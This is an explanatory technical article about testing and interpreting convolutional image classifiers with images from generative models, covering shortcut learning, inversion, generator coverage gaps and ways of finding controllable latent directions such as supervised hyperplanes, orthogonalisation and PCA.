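# Testing and explaining convolutional networks with image factors learned by generative models

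## Why networks are tested with generated images

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a program that takes in an image and outputs a set of scores, usually one for each category it can tell apart. Engineers create it by fitting millions of internal numbers to a large collection of labelled pictures, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Such networks sort photographs, read medical scans and match faces, often very accurately, but it is hard to know what in a picture their scores depend on. One way to find out is to generate images with a second program so that they differ in one known respect, such as the pose of a face or the colour behind a chair, then feed them to the network and record what changes inside it and in its scores.

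### From pixels to scores

A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer slides a filter, a patch of weights a few pixels wide, over this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. The sums form a map, or channel, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own channel. A "unit" is either a channel or a single artificial neuron. Negative sums typically become zero, and at some layers a pooling step shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Each later layer takes the previous layer's maps as its input, so units in higher layers depend on larger areas of the image and on more complicated combinations of patterns.

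Many older networks end with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer below. The last layer has one unit per class, whose raw value is the class's logit. A final formula converts the logits to probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Testers usually want the logit as well as the answer, because a change in the image can shift a logit slightly without changing the answer. For example, in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) recorded a face-recognition network's real-valued output for the target person, before the step that picks one person out of 2,000.

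Training typically starts from random weights. The network processes labelled images in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not specify which features of a cow should count towards the label "cow", so the network can learn to use any feature that reduces the error.

### What accuracy leaves open

A trained network is usually tested by measuring its accuracy on new photographs from the same source as the training set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used a toy example to show that this test can reveal little about what a network has learned. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new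 pictures with the same layout, but when the stars and moons swapped positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules solve the original task (go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels), and testing on more pictures with the same layout can't show which one the network uses.

That network was fully connected, and the sliding filters of a CNN would rule out this particular trick, but not others. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. In both cases, two features occurred together in the images. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works only while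 such features occur together.

Knowing which feature in a dataset goes most reliably with the label is not enough to predict which shortcut a network will learn. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the features a network uses depend both on how well they predict the label and on how easily the network can extract them from the image, so it may use a less reliable feature that is easier to extract. The problem has persisted as networks have improved. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) still starts from classifiers that fail badly when the background stops matching the label.

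Collecting photographs with unusual backgrounds is of limited use for testing networks. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of CLIP models, which match images with text, argues that accuracy may drop on such photographs for reasons other than the background, such as confusion between two similar classes. It addresses this problem by varying the images in a controlled way.

A long dispute about texture shows how much test results depend on controlling what changes in an image. In an influential experiment, Geirhos and colleagues pasted the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin on a cat. CNNs mostly went by the texture and people by the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that the texture also filled the background and carried colour and bits of outline. They weakened one cue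 at a time instead. A ResNet50 (a common CNN) with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With modern training, the ResNet50 kept 62% of its accuracy after shuffling.

However, shuffling suppressed shape more than smoothing suppressed texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing at almost the same setting left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Their result weakens the older claim, but it is less decisive about how the network weighs shape and texture. A clearer answer requires images in which one property changes by a known amount and the others stay the same.

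### Sorting photographs and changing one thing

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) distinguish observational from experimental tests, as is standard in medicine and the social sciences. In an observational test, the tester labels existing photographs for the attributes of interest, groups them by those labels and compares the error rates. In an experimental test, the tester changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed, so any change in the output must come from that attribute.

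Their example of the problem with the first kind is a set of portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa. Very few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. If a gender classifier makes more mistakes on the dark-skinned women, the cause might be skin colour or hair length, since the two are correlated in these portraits. Statistical adjustment could in principle separate them, but only if someone has labelled hair length and the set contains enough examples of the rare combinations.

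The experimental test needs pairs of pictures that rarely occur naturally. One way to get them is to edit photographs. One earlier team recoloured the skin in pictures of real people but, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, thought that editing hair length as well would be too laborious. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore used generated images of faces to test for bias.

### Generators and latent vectors

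A generator is a trained network that takes a list of numbers and produces an image, the reverse of what a classifier does. The list of numbers is the latent vector, usually written z, and the image is G(z). All possible latent vectors together form the latent space. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which one draws z at random from a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and each draw gives a new image. It is hard to get two latent vectors, z and z′, whose images show the same face and differ only in hair length, but given such a pair, the effect of hair length on the classifier's logit f for that face is f(G(z′)) − f(G(z)).

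*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two networks train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator's input is a random vector called the latent code. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one vector to another, the generated image changed gradually from a handwritten 1 to a 5. Training can go wrong so that the generator maps many different vectors to the same image, and its output then lacks the variety that a tester needs.

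*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a distribution over short latent codes, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards faithful rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a standard Gaussian, so that a random code will also decode to something sensible. The encoder can give any photograph a code directly. The drawback is blur, which *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) attributes to the usual squared-error measure of rebuilding, because it pulls uncertain pixels towards their average.

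Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added random noise to training images on a schedule of 1,000 steps and trained a network to predict the noise. The model makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It is less obvious which part of a diffusion model should count as the latent code. The starting noise can serve if the later steps add no randomness, but it has as many numbers as the image. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied the activations in the narrowest layer of the denoising network, across all steps. Swapping these activations between two generated portraits swapped features such as gender but left the backgrounds alone, so they hold most of the high-level content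 but don't determine the whole picture. Many newer systems first compress the image with an encoder and run the diffusion on the compressed version, as *Underlying Semantic Diffusion for Effective and Efficient In-Context Learning* (2025) describes, so the compressed version is another candidate for the latent code.

### Two routes to a controlled image

In 2018 Xu and colleagues argued that progress in understanding CNNs depends on better control of the information that the networks learn, and they proposed two ways to get it. One is to engineer a generative model of faces, objects or scenes directly, with factors that people define and statistics that match the real world. The other is to model very large databases of such images, perhaps with CNNs, and work with the latent factors that the model finds. They used the first approach, with a 3D face model fitted to scans of 872 real people.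 They judged that GANs at the time produced images of reasonable quality but lacked explicit parameters for properties such as the 3D shape of a face.

The engineered model clearly gives the tester more control. Its factors are settings in a program, so a tester can turn a head by exactly 15 degrees without changing the lighting, and can render every combination of settings, including those that photographs almost never contain. But somebody has to build each factor. A 3D face model can't render kitchens, and if nobody modeled beards, no test will reveal a sensitivity to beards. The images also tend to look like renderings. A network trained on photographs might respond differently to them for that reason alone, so the tester has to check whether it does.

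Learned generators can produce images that look close to photographs. They cover as much variation as the image collection they learned from, including kinds that nobody listed beforehand. They are also cheap to run. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tested vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures), used the image generator Stable Diffusion to verify suspected misleading cues, and the 3,880 images cost about $310.

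The learned route does not provide a separate, labelled control for each attribute. Hair length, for example, may not correspond to any single number in the latent vector, and a change that lengthens the hair may also alter the apparent age or sex, a fault known as entanglement. The generator can also learn the same correlations that made photographs unsuitable. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that StyleGAN2, the GAN they used, produced mostly Caucasian-looking faces when they sampled it at random, which they attributed to its training photographs. They asked human observers to label the generated images to account for attributes that still changed together. The learned route can therefore recover much of the control, but only through extra work after training, and the result is approximate, whereas the engineered model is exact.

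### Viewpoint, style and colour in rendered objects

*Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (Aubry and Russell, 2015) is an early study that used exact control over images to test CNNs. Aubry and Russell rendered nearly 2,900 3D computer models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, systematically varying the rotation (36 angles), position in the frame (36), size (40), position of the light (36) and colour (125). They fed the images to three CNNs. AlexNet and VGG (here a fairly small network of that family) were trained to classify objects. Places had the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained on photographs of scenes, so a difference between Places and AlexNet should come from training rather than architecture.

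For each network they recorded the responses of three layers near the top: pool5, the last pooling layer, and then fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers before the logits. The aim was to split each response into parts. Take rotation and style, where "style" means which particular chair or car the picture contains. Let F(v, s) be a layer's response to model s from viewpoint v, after subtracting the average response over all pictures. Averaging F over all the models at one viewpoint leaves the part due to viewpoint, V(v). Averaging over all viewpoints of one model leaves the part due to style, S(s). Whatever these two fail to account for is a remainder, R(v, s), which holds effects specific to a combination, such as armrests that only show from the side. So

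F(v, s) = V(v) + S(s) + R(v, s)

and, because the renderer supplied every model from every viewpoint, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

var(F) = var(V) + var(S) + var(R).

Dividing the variance of each part by var(F) gives that part's share of the layer's variation. The second equation would generally not hold for photographs, because some chairs are photographed mostly from the front, so the viewpoint part would also reflect some differences in style.

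The figures below average over the five categories, and "viewpoint" covers rotation, position and size.

| Network | Viewpoint, pool5 to fc7 | Style, pool5 to fc7 | Remainder, pool5 to fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% to 15.6% | 28.2% to 49.4% | 45.0% to 35.0% |
| Places | 26.8% to 17.8% | 26.8% to 49.4% | 46.8% to 32.9% |
| VGG | 21.2% to 12.3% | 26.4% to 56.2% | 52.4% to 31.5% |

In all three networks, the higher layers vary less with viewpoint and more with the identity of the object. The remainder also shrinks, so the effects of the two factors come closer to being additive. The trend is strongest in VGG. Aubry and Russell asked whether this is related to VGG's better performance at classifying objects, but did not answer the question.

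Aubry and Russell varied the object's colour against style and, in a separate run, the background's colour against style. At fc7 in the Places network, object and background colour had almost equal shares, 34.9% and 35.1%. Object colour had the larger share in AlexNet, 24.0% against 14.4%, and in VGG, 25.0% against 14.3%. To explain the difference, they hypothesise that background colour is a better clue to a scene than to an object.

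However, they had also run a simpler test with a plain coloured square on a plain background, in which the background had the larger share in all three networks (39.9% against 19.2% in AlexNet). Two sets of exactly controlled images had therefore given opposite results for the same layer, and exact control alone could not show which was the better guide to how AlexNet responds to photographs. The rendered objects probably are, because a flat square is not much like anything the network was trained on.

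A factor's share of the variation depends on how far the factor ranges, so a full turn of the object will produce more variation than a turn of ten degrees. A large share for background colour shows that a layer's response varies with the colour, but it does not prove that the colour affects the network's answer, because the last layer Aubry and Russell analysed was the one before the logits.

They also checked whether the findings hold for photographs. For each of 1,000 photographs of chairs, they found the rendered view with the most similar AlexNet response. Among the images they could score, the match's orientation was correct to within 20 degrees for 60% with pool5 but only 26% with fc7, which fits the loss of viewpoint information in the higher layers. They also repeated the split on existing photographs of 80 real objects, each taken from 41 viewpoints. AlexNet's share for rotation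 fell from 35.4% at pool5 to 29.5% at fc7, while the share for style rose from 21.6% to 30.5%. These changes are in the same direction as for the renderings but smaller. It is hard to tell whether they are smaller because the objects are real or because there are only 80 of them, and photographing a few thousand chairs and cars on a turntable would be slow and expensive.

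## Choosing a generator and knowing what it cannot produce

A learned generator removes the need for a turntable, but it can only produce images that resemble its training images. The choice of generator therefore limits what a tester can find out about a network.

The generator has to cover the kind of image the network normally receives, and the details of its training collection matter as much as the general subject. For example, many face generators were trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its creators used software to align and crop the photographs, so the faces are all about the same size and in about the same place. A generator trained on FFHQ can turn a head or age a face, but it can't move the face to a corner of the picture the way Aubry and Russell moved their chairs. The tester would have to shift the image afterwards.

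Realism matters too, but the most realistic generator is not always the most useful. Midjourney, a commercial service, makes images from written descriptions and doesn't give users access to a latent vector, so a tester can ask for longer hair but can't lengthen the hair of a given face by a small, fixed amount.

Some tests also have to start from real photographs. To explain why a classifier called a particular retina diseased, for example, a tester must first find a latent vector that reproduces the photograph of that retina. This step, called inversion, is much easier with some generators than others. It isn't needed for general questions, such as whether hair length affects a gender classifier, because the tester can use faces made from random latent vectors.

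### Generators for faces, objects and scenes

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested face classifiers with StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. StyleGAN2 takes much of its design from the original StyleGAN, which *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced along with the FFHQ photographs. The generator starts with a noise vector z of 512 random numbers, which an eight-layer network converts into an intermediate vector w of the same length. The rest of the generator builds the image in stages, from a 4 by 4 grid up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At each layer, a linear formula turns w into style coordinates, which control how much weight each of the layer's channels gets.

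Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, describe how StyleGAN2 applies them. Each incoming channel i has one style coordinate, sᵢ. Let θᵢⱼₖ be the filter weight that connects incoming channel i to outgoing channel j at position k of the filter. The layer computes

θ′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · θᵢⱼₖ

θ″ᵢⱼₖ = θ′ᵢⱼₖ / √(Σᵢ,ₖ θ′ᵢⱼₖ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division keeps the overall strength of each outgoing channel about the same, so raising sᵢ gives channel i a larger share of the result. A tester can therefore change z, w or a single style coordinate.

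Different layers of the generator control different image factors. Karras and colleagues found that copying the styles of the coarsest layers from one face to another transferred the pose, face shape and glasses, while copying those of the finest layers mainly transferred the colour scheme. The generator also receives fresh random noise at every layer, which determines details such as where individual hairs lie. A tester who wants to change only one factor should keep this noise fixed, or the hairs will move as well.

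BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced in 2018, covers a much wider range of subjects. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes an object class and a noise vector as input. This suits tests of ImageNet classifiers, because the generator and the classifier then share a list of classes and a source of photographs. But BigGAN has no equivalent of w, so a tester usually has to work with the noise vector.

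Several teams have trained scene generators on LSUN, a database of scene and object photographs, usually with a separate generator for each category, such as bedrooms or churches. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the coarse layers mostly set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers determine the furniture, and the fine layers determine colours and materials. Karras and colleagues noticed that many of these bedrooms also had severe compression artefacts, which the generator had learned from its low-quality training photographs.

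Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which run the diffusion on a compressed version of the image, can cover nearly any subject if they learn from captioned images collected across the web. A tester can describe a cow on a beach in words without first finding a direction in latent space for beaches. However, changing one word of the description, such as "beach", may also change the cow.

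*Escaping the SpuriVerse* used Stable Diffusion in 2025 to study misleading cues. StyleGAN2 is also still in use. In October 2026, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues examined it alongside latent diffusion in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, although they measured how well a detector can recognise generated images rather than using the images to test a classifier.

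### Finding the latent vector of a photograph

Inversion by optimisation starts from a trial vector. A program generates the image, measures its distance from the photograph x, adjusts the vector to reduce that distance, and repeats this many times. It is looking for

z* = argmin_z ℓ(G(z), x)

which means the z that makes the distance ℓ as small as possible. The distance usually combines differences between pixels with differences between the features that a CNN computes from the two images. The search can get stuck at a vector that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

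The alternative is an encoder, a second network trained to predict the latent vector from the image. It needs only one pass per photograph, but its estimate is often rough. Testers can also combine the two methods by starting the optimisation from the encoder's estimate.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared ways to recover an image's latent vector, using a 15-layer GAN that generates churches. They tested 100 generated images with known latent vectors. Optimisation alone recovered neither the vectors nor the images accurately. An ordinary encoder did slightly better, and combining the two was still far from satisfactory. They got nearly perfect reconstructions only when they searched for a set of activations partway through the generator instead of a latent vector.

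StyleGAN2 is easier to invert because its training includes a penalty that encourages steps of equal size in w to change the image by equal amounts. Karras and colleagues used optimisation to recover its generated images almost perfectly, but their reconstructions of real photographs clearly differed from the originals, even when the photographs came from the training set.

Letting the search choose a different w for each layer improves the fit, but it also lets the search match photographs that the generator could never have produced from a single w. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, report that StyleGAN can reproduce the pixels and textures of images from outside its training domain, but that small changes to the recovered vectors then badly distort the picture. Such vectors are nearly useless for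 testing, because the tester needs to make small changes to them.

Their remedy is to model the distribution of ordinary latent vectors and penalise solutions far from it. This tends to make the reconstruction less like the original image, and how much that matters depends on the test. A reconstructed retina that has lost its lesion is useless for explaining a diagnosis, however easy it is to edit. In a study of hair length across thousands of faces, it may not matter if a reconstruction looks like a slightly different person.

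### Missing image types

A generator can produce consistently good pictures and still leave things out. To find out what was missing, Bau and colleagues used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. They compared the area each class covered in 10,000 generated images and in 10,000 training photographs. People, cars and fences covered less area in the generated church images than in the training photographs.

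They also summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts of the classes in the generated and training images. The matrices Σ_g and Σ_t describe how much those counts vary and which classes tend to occur together. The distance is zero if the averages and the matrices both match. For bedrooms it was 428.4 with WGAN-GP, an older GAN, 85.2 with Progressive GAN and 22.6 with StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs had a distance of 5.57, so StyleGAN was fairly close, but it still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

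These counts can't show whether the missing people were absent or badly drawn. To find out, Bau and colleagues used their search for activations partway through the generator to reconstruct photographs that contained people. The later layers alone can produce every image the whole generator can, and more, so if a nearly perfect search of those layers fails to reproduce a person, the whole generator can't produce that person either. Large human figures were missing from the reconstructions, as if they had never been part of the scene.

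An object the generator cannot produce can also turn into something else. When a bedroom generator reconstructed a photograph of a dining room, the table with its white cloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. A scene classifier that labelled this reconstruction "bedroom" would be correct.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) reviews possible reasons why GANs fail to produce some types of image. One is that GAN training can amount to minimising a measure that penalises implausible images heavily but missing ones only mildly. Another is that a discriminator of limited size can't, in general, detect that types are missing.

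Testers can also lose variety by their own choice of settings. A common way to improve the average quality of StyleGAN's images is to replace w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average of w and ψ is less than 1. This pulls every face towards an average face, so the unusual ones become rarer. If a classifier fails mainly on unusual faces, a tester who sets ψ too low may never see it fail.

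### Skew from the database

Some types of image are rare rather than missing. Karras and colleagues acknowledged that FFHQ inherits the biases of Flickr. For example, Balakrishnan and colleagues got mostly Caucasian-looking faces when they sampled at random. Rare types are easier to deal with than missing ones because the tester doesn't have to sample at random. Balakrishnan and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance by using human labels to steer towards the parts of latent space that contained the faces they needed.

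Steering works only if the generator can produce the required face. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set with no long-haired men, from which the generator learns to avoid that combination. A tester may need images of long-haired men to separate hair length from sex. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no tool for estimating which faces and combinations of attributes a given generator cannot produce.

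The simplest way to detect skew is to label a random sample of generated images and count the labels. Standard quality scores such as precision and recall are a poor substitute because they don't show which kinds of image are missing. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training photographs, and recall is the share of training photographs that the generator can produce. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, Karras and colleagues measured a precision of 0.689 and a recall of 0.492. That recall suggests that the generator misses a lot of what is in the training set.

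Recall can also be unaffected by severe skew in a generator's output. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a test with 10,000 generated handwritten digits, a thousand of each. The experimenters replaced more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Precision and recall did not change until the other digits were all gone, because both scores depend on whether each type of image occurs, not on how often.

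### Artefacts and the gap from real photographs

Some faults in a generator are hard to see. Karras and colleagues found blobs resembling water droplets in images from the original StyleGAN. Even when an image showed no obvious blob, there was one in the generator's internal maps. They also found that when a generated face turned, the teeth could stay aligned with the camera instead of following the head. If a tester had used that generator to study how a network responds to pose, the measured response would have included any reaction to the misplaced teeth. They designed StyleGAN2 to remove both faults.

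Rafi and colleagues measured the remaining gap. They trained detectors to separate the FFHQ photographs from an equal number of faces made by generators trained on those photographs. They then removed information from both sets, for instance by shrinking the images, and trained new detectors. The table gives the best detector's accuracy on images not used in training, where guessing would score 50%.

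| What the detector received | StyleGAN2 | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Image at 64×64 pixels | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Image at 16×16 pixels | 86.2% | 73.7% |
| Image at 4×4 pixels | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Map of the regions of the face | 76.1% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 75.0% |

Fine pixel patterns can't explain all of this, because most of them disappear at 16 by 16 pixels. Rafi and colleagues conclude that the differences extend from fine texture to the layout of the face. The results for regions and landmarks are a little less certain, because other networks extracted these from the images, and an invisible artefact might have affected their output.

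The gap also exists for everyday objects. At 16 by 16 pixels, a detector separated ImageNet photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with 91.1% accuracy, and from Midjourney images with 78.4%. But these generators were not trained on ImageNet alone, so some of the gap may come from differences between photo collections rather than from flaws in the generators.

Unlike a detector, an ordinary classifier isn't trained to find whatever differs between real and generated images. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) compared the two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using images from a diffusion model trained on the same photographs. The detector showed a clear gap between real and generated images, but the two sets overlapped considerably in the features of a classifier trained only to name the objects.

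*GenSyn10* (2026) reports a similar result for 60,000 images from three generators. The images' precision and recall relative to CIFAR-10 were only 0.244 and 0.263, yet the best classifier trained on the real photographs labelled 96.86% of them correctly. This accuracy is reassuring about the classifier's predicted labels but gives little information about its logits.

A network can also do well on generated images and badly on photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier deliberately trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. Tests on synthetic images alone would not reveal the problem. Nobody would train a useful network this way, and in models trained normally on synthetic images, the error on synthetic images roughly indicated the size of the error on real ones. Still, a tester can't assume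 that the two errors will be similar, especially for a network trained on photographs.

### Comparing photographs with their reconstructions

The most direct check is to run the network on photographs and their reconstructions before changing any factor. If ẑ is the latent vector found for photograph x, the tester compares the logits f(x) and f(G(ẑ)). A large difference means that the reconstruction has lost or gained something that affects the network's output.

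Suppose a smile detector gives a photograph a logit of 3.0 and its reconstruction a logit of 1.2. Lengthening the hair in the reconstruction lowers the logit by 0.3, to 0.9, but reconstruction alone had already lowered it by 1.8. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction, rather than with the photograph, cancels the reconstruction error only if the error affects both images equally, which it may not. I would put little weight on the 0.3 unless a similar shift appeared across many faces.

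The tester should check each class separately, because an average can hide complete failure on one class. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), a generator trained on retina photographs without input from the classifier produced only images that the classifier called healthy. If most of the photographs in a check showed healthy eyes, the average agreement could look excellent even though the generator reconstructed every diseased eye as healthy. The paper's method counters this by including the classifier in the generator's training and penalising differences between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and the reconstruction.

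Faces made from random latent vectors have no original to compare with, so the tester can instead compare the network's errors on them with its errors on similar labelled photographs. The tester can also discard images that people rate as fake, though this won't remove artefacts that people can't see. Editing can also add a fault that the reconstruction didn't have. For a factor such as pose, if the tester has photographs of the same person from two angles, they can turn the reconstruction of one to match the other, then check whether the network responds in the same way to the edited image and the real photograph.

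## Finding the factors in the latent space

Once a generator has passed these checks, the tester still has to find out which change to its latent vector lengthens the hair and leaves everything else alone. Most methods look for a latent direction n, a fixed list of numbers that the tester adds to the latent vector in larger or smaller amounts:

z′ = z + αn

The multiplier α sets the strength of the edit. In GANs, moving in a straight line through latent space often changes little besides one visible property, though nothing guarantees this. The methods for finding such directions differ mainly in whether someone has to name the property in advance.

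### Fitting a direction to labels

Balakrishnan and colleagues chose their attributes first. They drew 5,000 random noise vectors, generated a face from each with StyleGAN2, and paid people online to rate the faces. Five people rated each face for each of seven attributes, such as age, skin colour and hair length, and for how fake it looked. The 200,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $2,400 in total.

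They then fitted a linear model for each attribute, which predicts the rating a from the latent vector:

a(z) = n·z + b

The dot product n·z multiplies each number in z by the matching weight in n and adds the results. For age, gender, skin colour and hair length, they used ridge regression, which keeps the squared prediction errors small while penalising large weights. For facial hair, makeup and smiling, they reduced the ratings to yes or no and used a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

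The vectors for which a(z) = 0 form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in a space of many dimensions. In the case of hair length, the model predicts longer hair on one side of it and shorter hair on the other. The list n is the hyperplane's normal. It points at right angles to the hyperplane, and the predicted rating rises fastest in that direction. If n has length 1, the tester can bring any face to the hyperplane with

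z₀ = z − (n·z + b)n

and then generate images from z₀ + cn for a series of evenly spaced values of c. The predicted rating of each image is simply c. Because every face starts from the hyperplane, the same c should give roughly the same hair length on every face. Balakrishnan and colleagues extended this to grids of faces, or transects, in which several attributes vary at once. They fitted the models to StyleGAN2's intermediate vectors rather than the noise vectors, because the attributes were easier to separate there.

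Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided labelling the faces with a classifier, which would have cost almost nothing, because the classifier's biases would then affect the fitted direction. Suppose gender and hair length lie along perpendicular axes of latent space, and a classifier's gender score equals the true gender value plus half the hair length. The fitted normal will then point along (1, 0.5), so every step that changes gender by 1 also changes hair length by 0.5. If another network's output changes across these images, the tester can't tell whether gender or hair length caused the change.

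Human raters may also rely on hair when they judge gender. This matters less here because Balakrishnan and colleagues define gender in their images as what onlookers report. The raters also agreed fairly well, with a median standard deviation across the five ratings of about a tenth of the scale for most attributes.

Moving along a direction can change another attribute more than the intended one. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, examined directions from InterFaceGAN, an earlier supervised method that takes its labels from classifiers. They moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction and scored the results with an attribute classifier. The smile direction raised the smile score by 0.60 and changed no other score by more than 0.07. The eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 and the gender score by 0.37. Biased labels may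 have mixed gender into the eyeglasses direction, or the generator may have learned that men wear glasses more often. The scoring classifier may also confuse the two attributes.

### Correcting for overlapping directions

When Balakrishnan and colleagues moved faces towards shorter hair, the faces also looked more masculine. The normals for hair length and gender were not at right angles, so moving a face along one also moved it along the other.

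In a two-dimensional example, attribute 1 has the normal n₁ = (1, 0) and attribute 2 has the normal n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A step changes each attribute by the dot product of the step with that attribute's normal, so a step of length 1 along n₁ changes attribute 1 by 1 but also changes attribute 2 by 0.6.

To remove the side effect, the tester subtracts from n₁ the part of it that points along n₂:

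v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This step leaves attribute 2 alone, but it changes attribute 1 by only 0.64. Dividing it by 0.64 restores the full change.

| Step | Length | Change in attribute 1 | Change in attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The corrected step is 25% longer than the original. In general, it is 1/√(1 − (n₁·n₂)²) times as long, a factor that grows quickly as the two normals become more alike. If their dot product were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the step would be 3.2 times as long as the original. Long steps are risky because they can take the latent vector into regions where the generator had little training and the linear model had few labelled examples.

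With more than two attributes, the tester subtracts the part of n₁ that lies in the space spanned by all the other normals. After Balakrishnan and colleagues did this, they could shorten the hair without making the face look more masculine. The correction barely changed the skin-colour direction, whose normal was already nearly perpendicular to the others.

This procedure, called orthogonalisation, protects only attributes that somebody has labelled. If nobody rated earrings, the corrected hair direction may still add them. Orthogonalisation also cancels the changes that the linear models predict, which sometimes differ from those that appear in the image. The edited images therefore need their own labels.

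### Principal components

Labelling thousands of images for every attribute is slow, and it only finds attributes that somebody thought of. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead computed a set of directions first and then looked at what each one changed in the images.

They used principal component analysis, or PCA. Given a cloud of points, PCA finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Applying it to the noise vectors would be pointless because they spread equally in all directions. StyleGAN's intermediate vectors w are more useful, because the network that produces them learned to arrange them during training. Härkönen and colleagues computed w for a large random sample of noise vectors and ran PCA on the results. If the columns of the matrix V are the principal components,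 an edit is

w′ = w + Vx

where each number in x is a separate control, initially set to zero.

BigGAN has no w, so they ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer instead. To carry each component back to the noise vector, they used regression. Let xⱼ be the position of sample j along one component and zⱼ the noise vector that produced it. The matching direction u is the one that minimises

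Σⱼ ‖u·xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

so adding a multiple of u to the noise vector moves the activations mainly along that component.

In all the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to roughly the first 20 components, and later ones altered appearance, background and detail. With a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, they fixed the coordinates along the first eight of the 512 components and randomised the rest. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed about the same while its coat and the background changed. When they randomised only the first eight, the pose changed and the appearance stayed about the same. Using eight randomly chosen directions instead did not separate pose and camera angle from appearance in this way.

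But a direction with a large spread can change more than one property. In the FFHQ generator, the second component mixed head rotation with gender. When Härkönen and colleagues applied the change to only the first three layers, it rotated the head with less effect on gender, because those layers mostly control the coarse layout. Similarly, one component changed hair colour when they applied it to just two of the middle layers. A person still has to find these combinations of components and layers by eye, and Härkönen and colleagues built a program with sliders for this.

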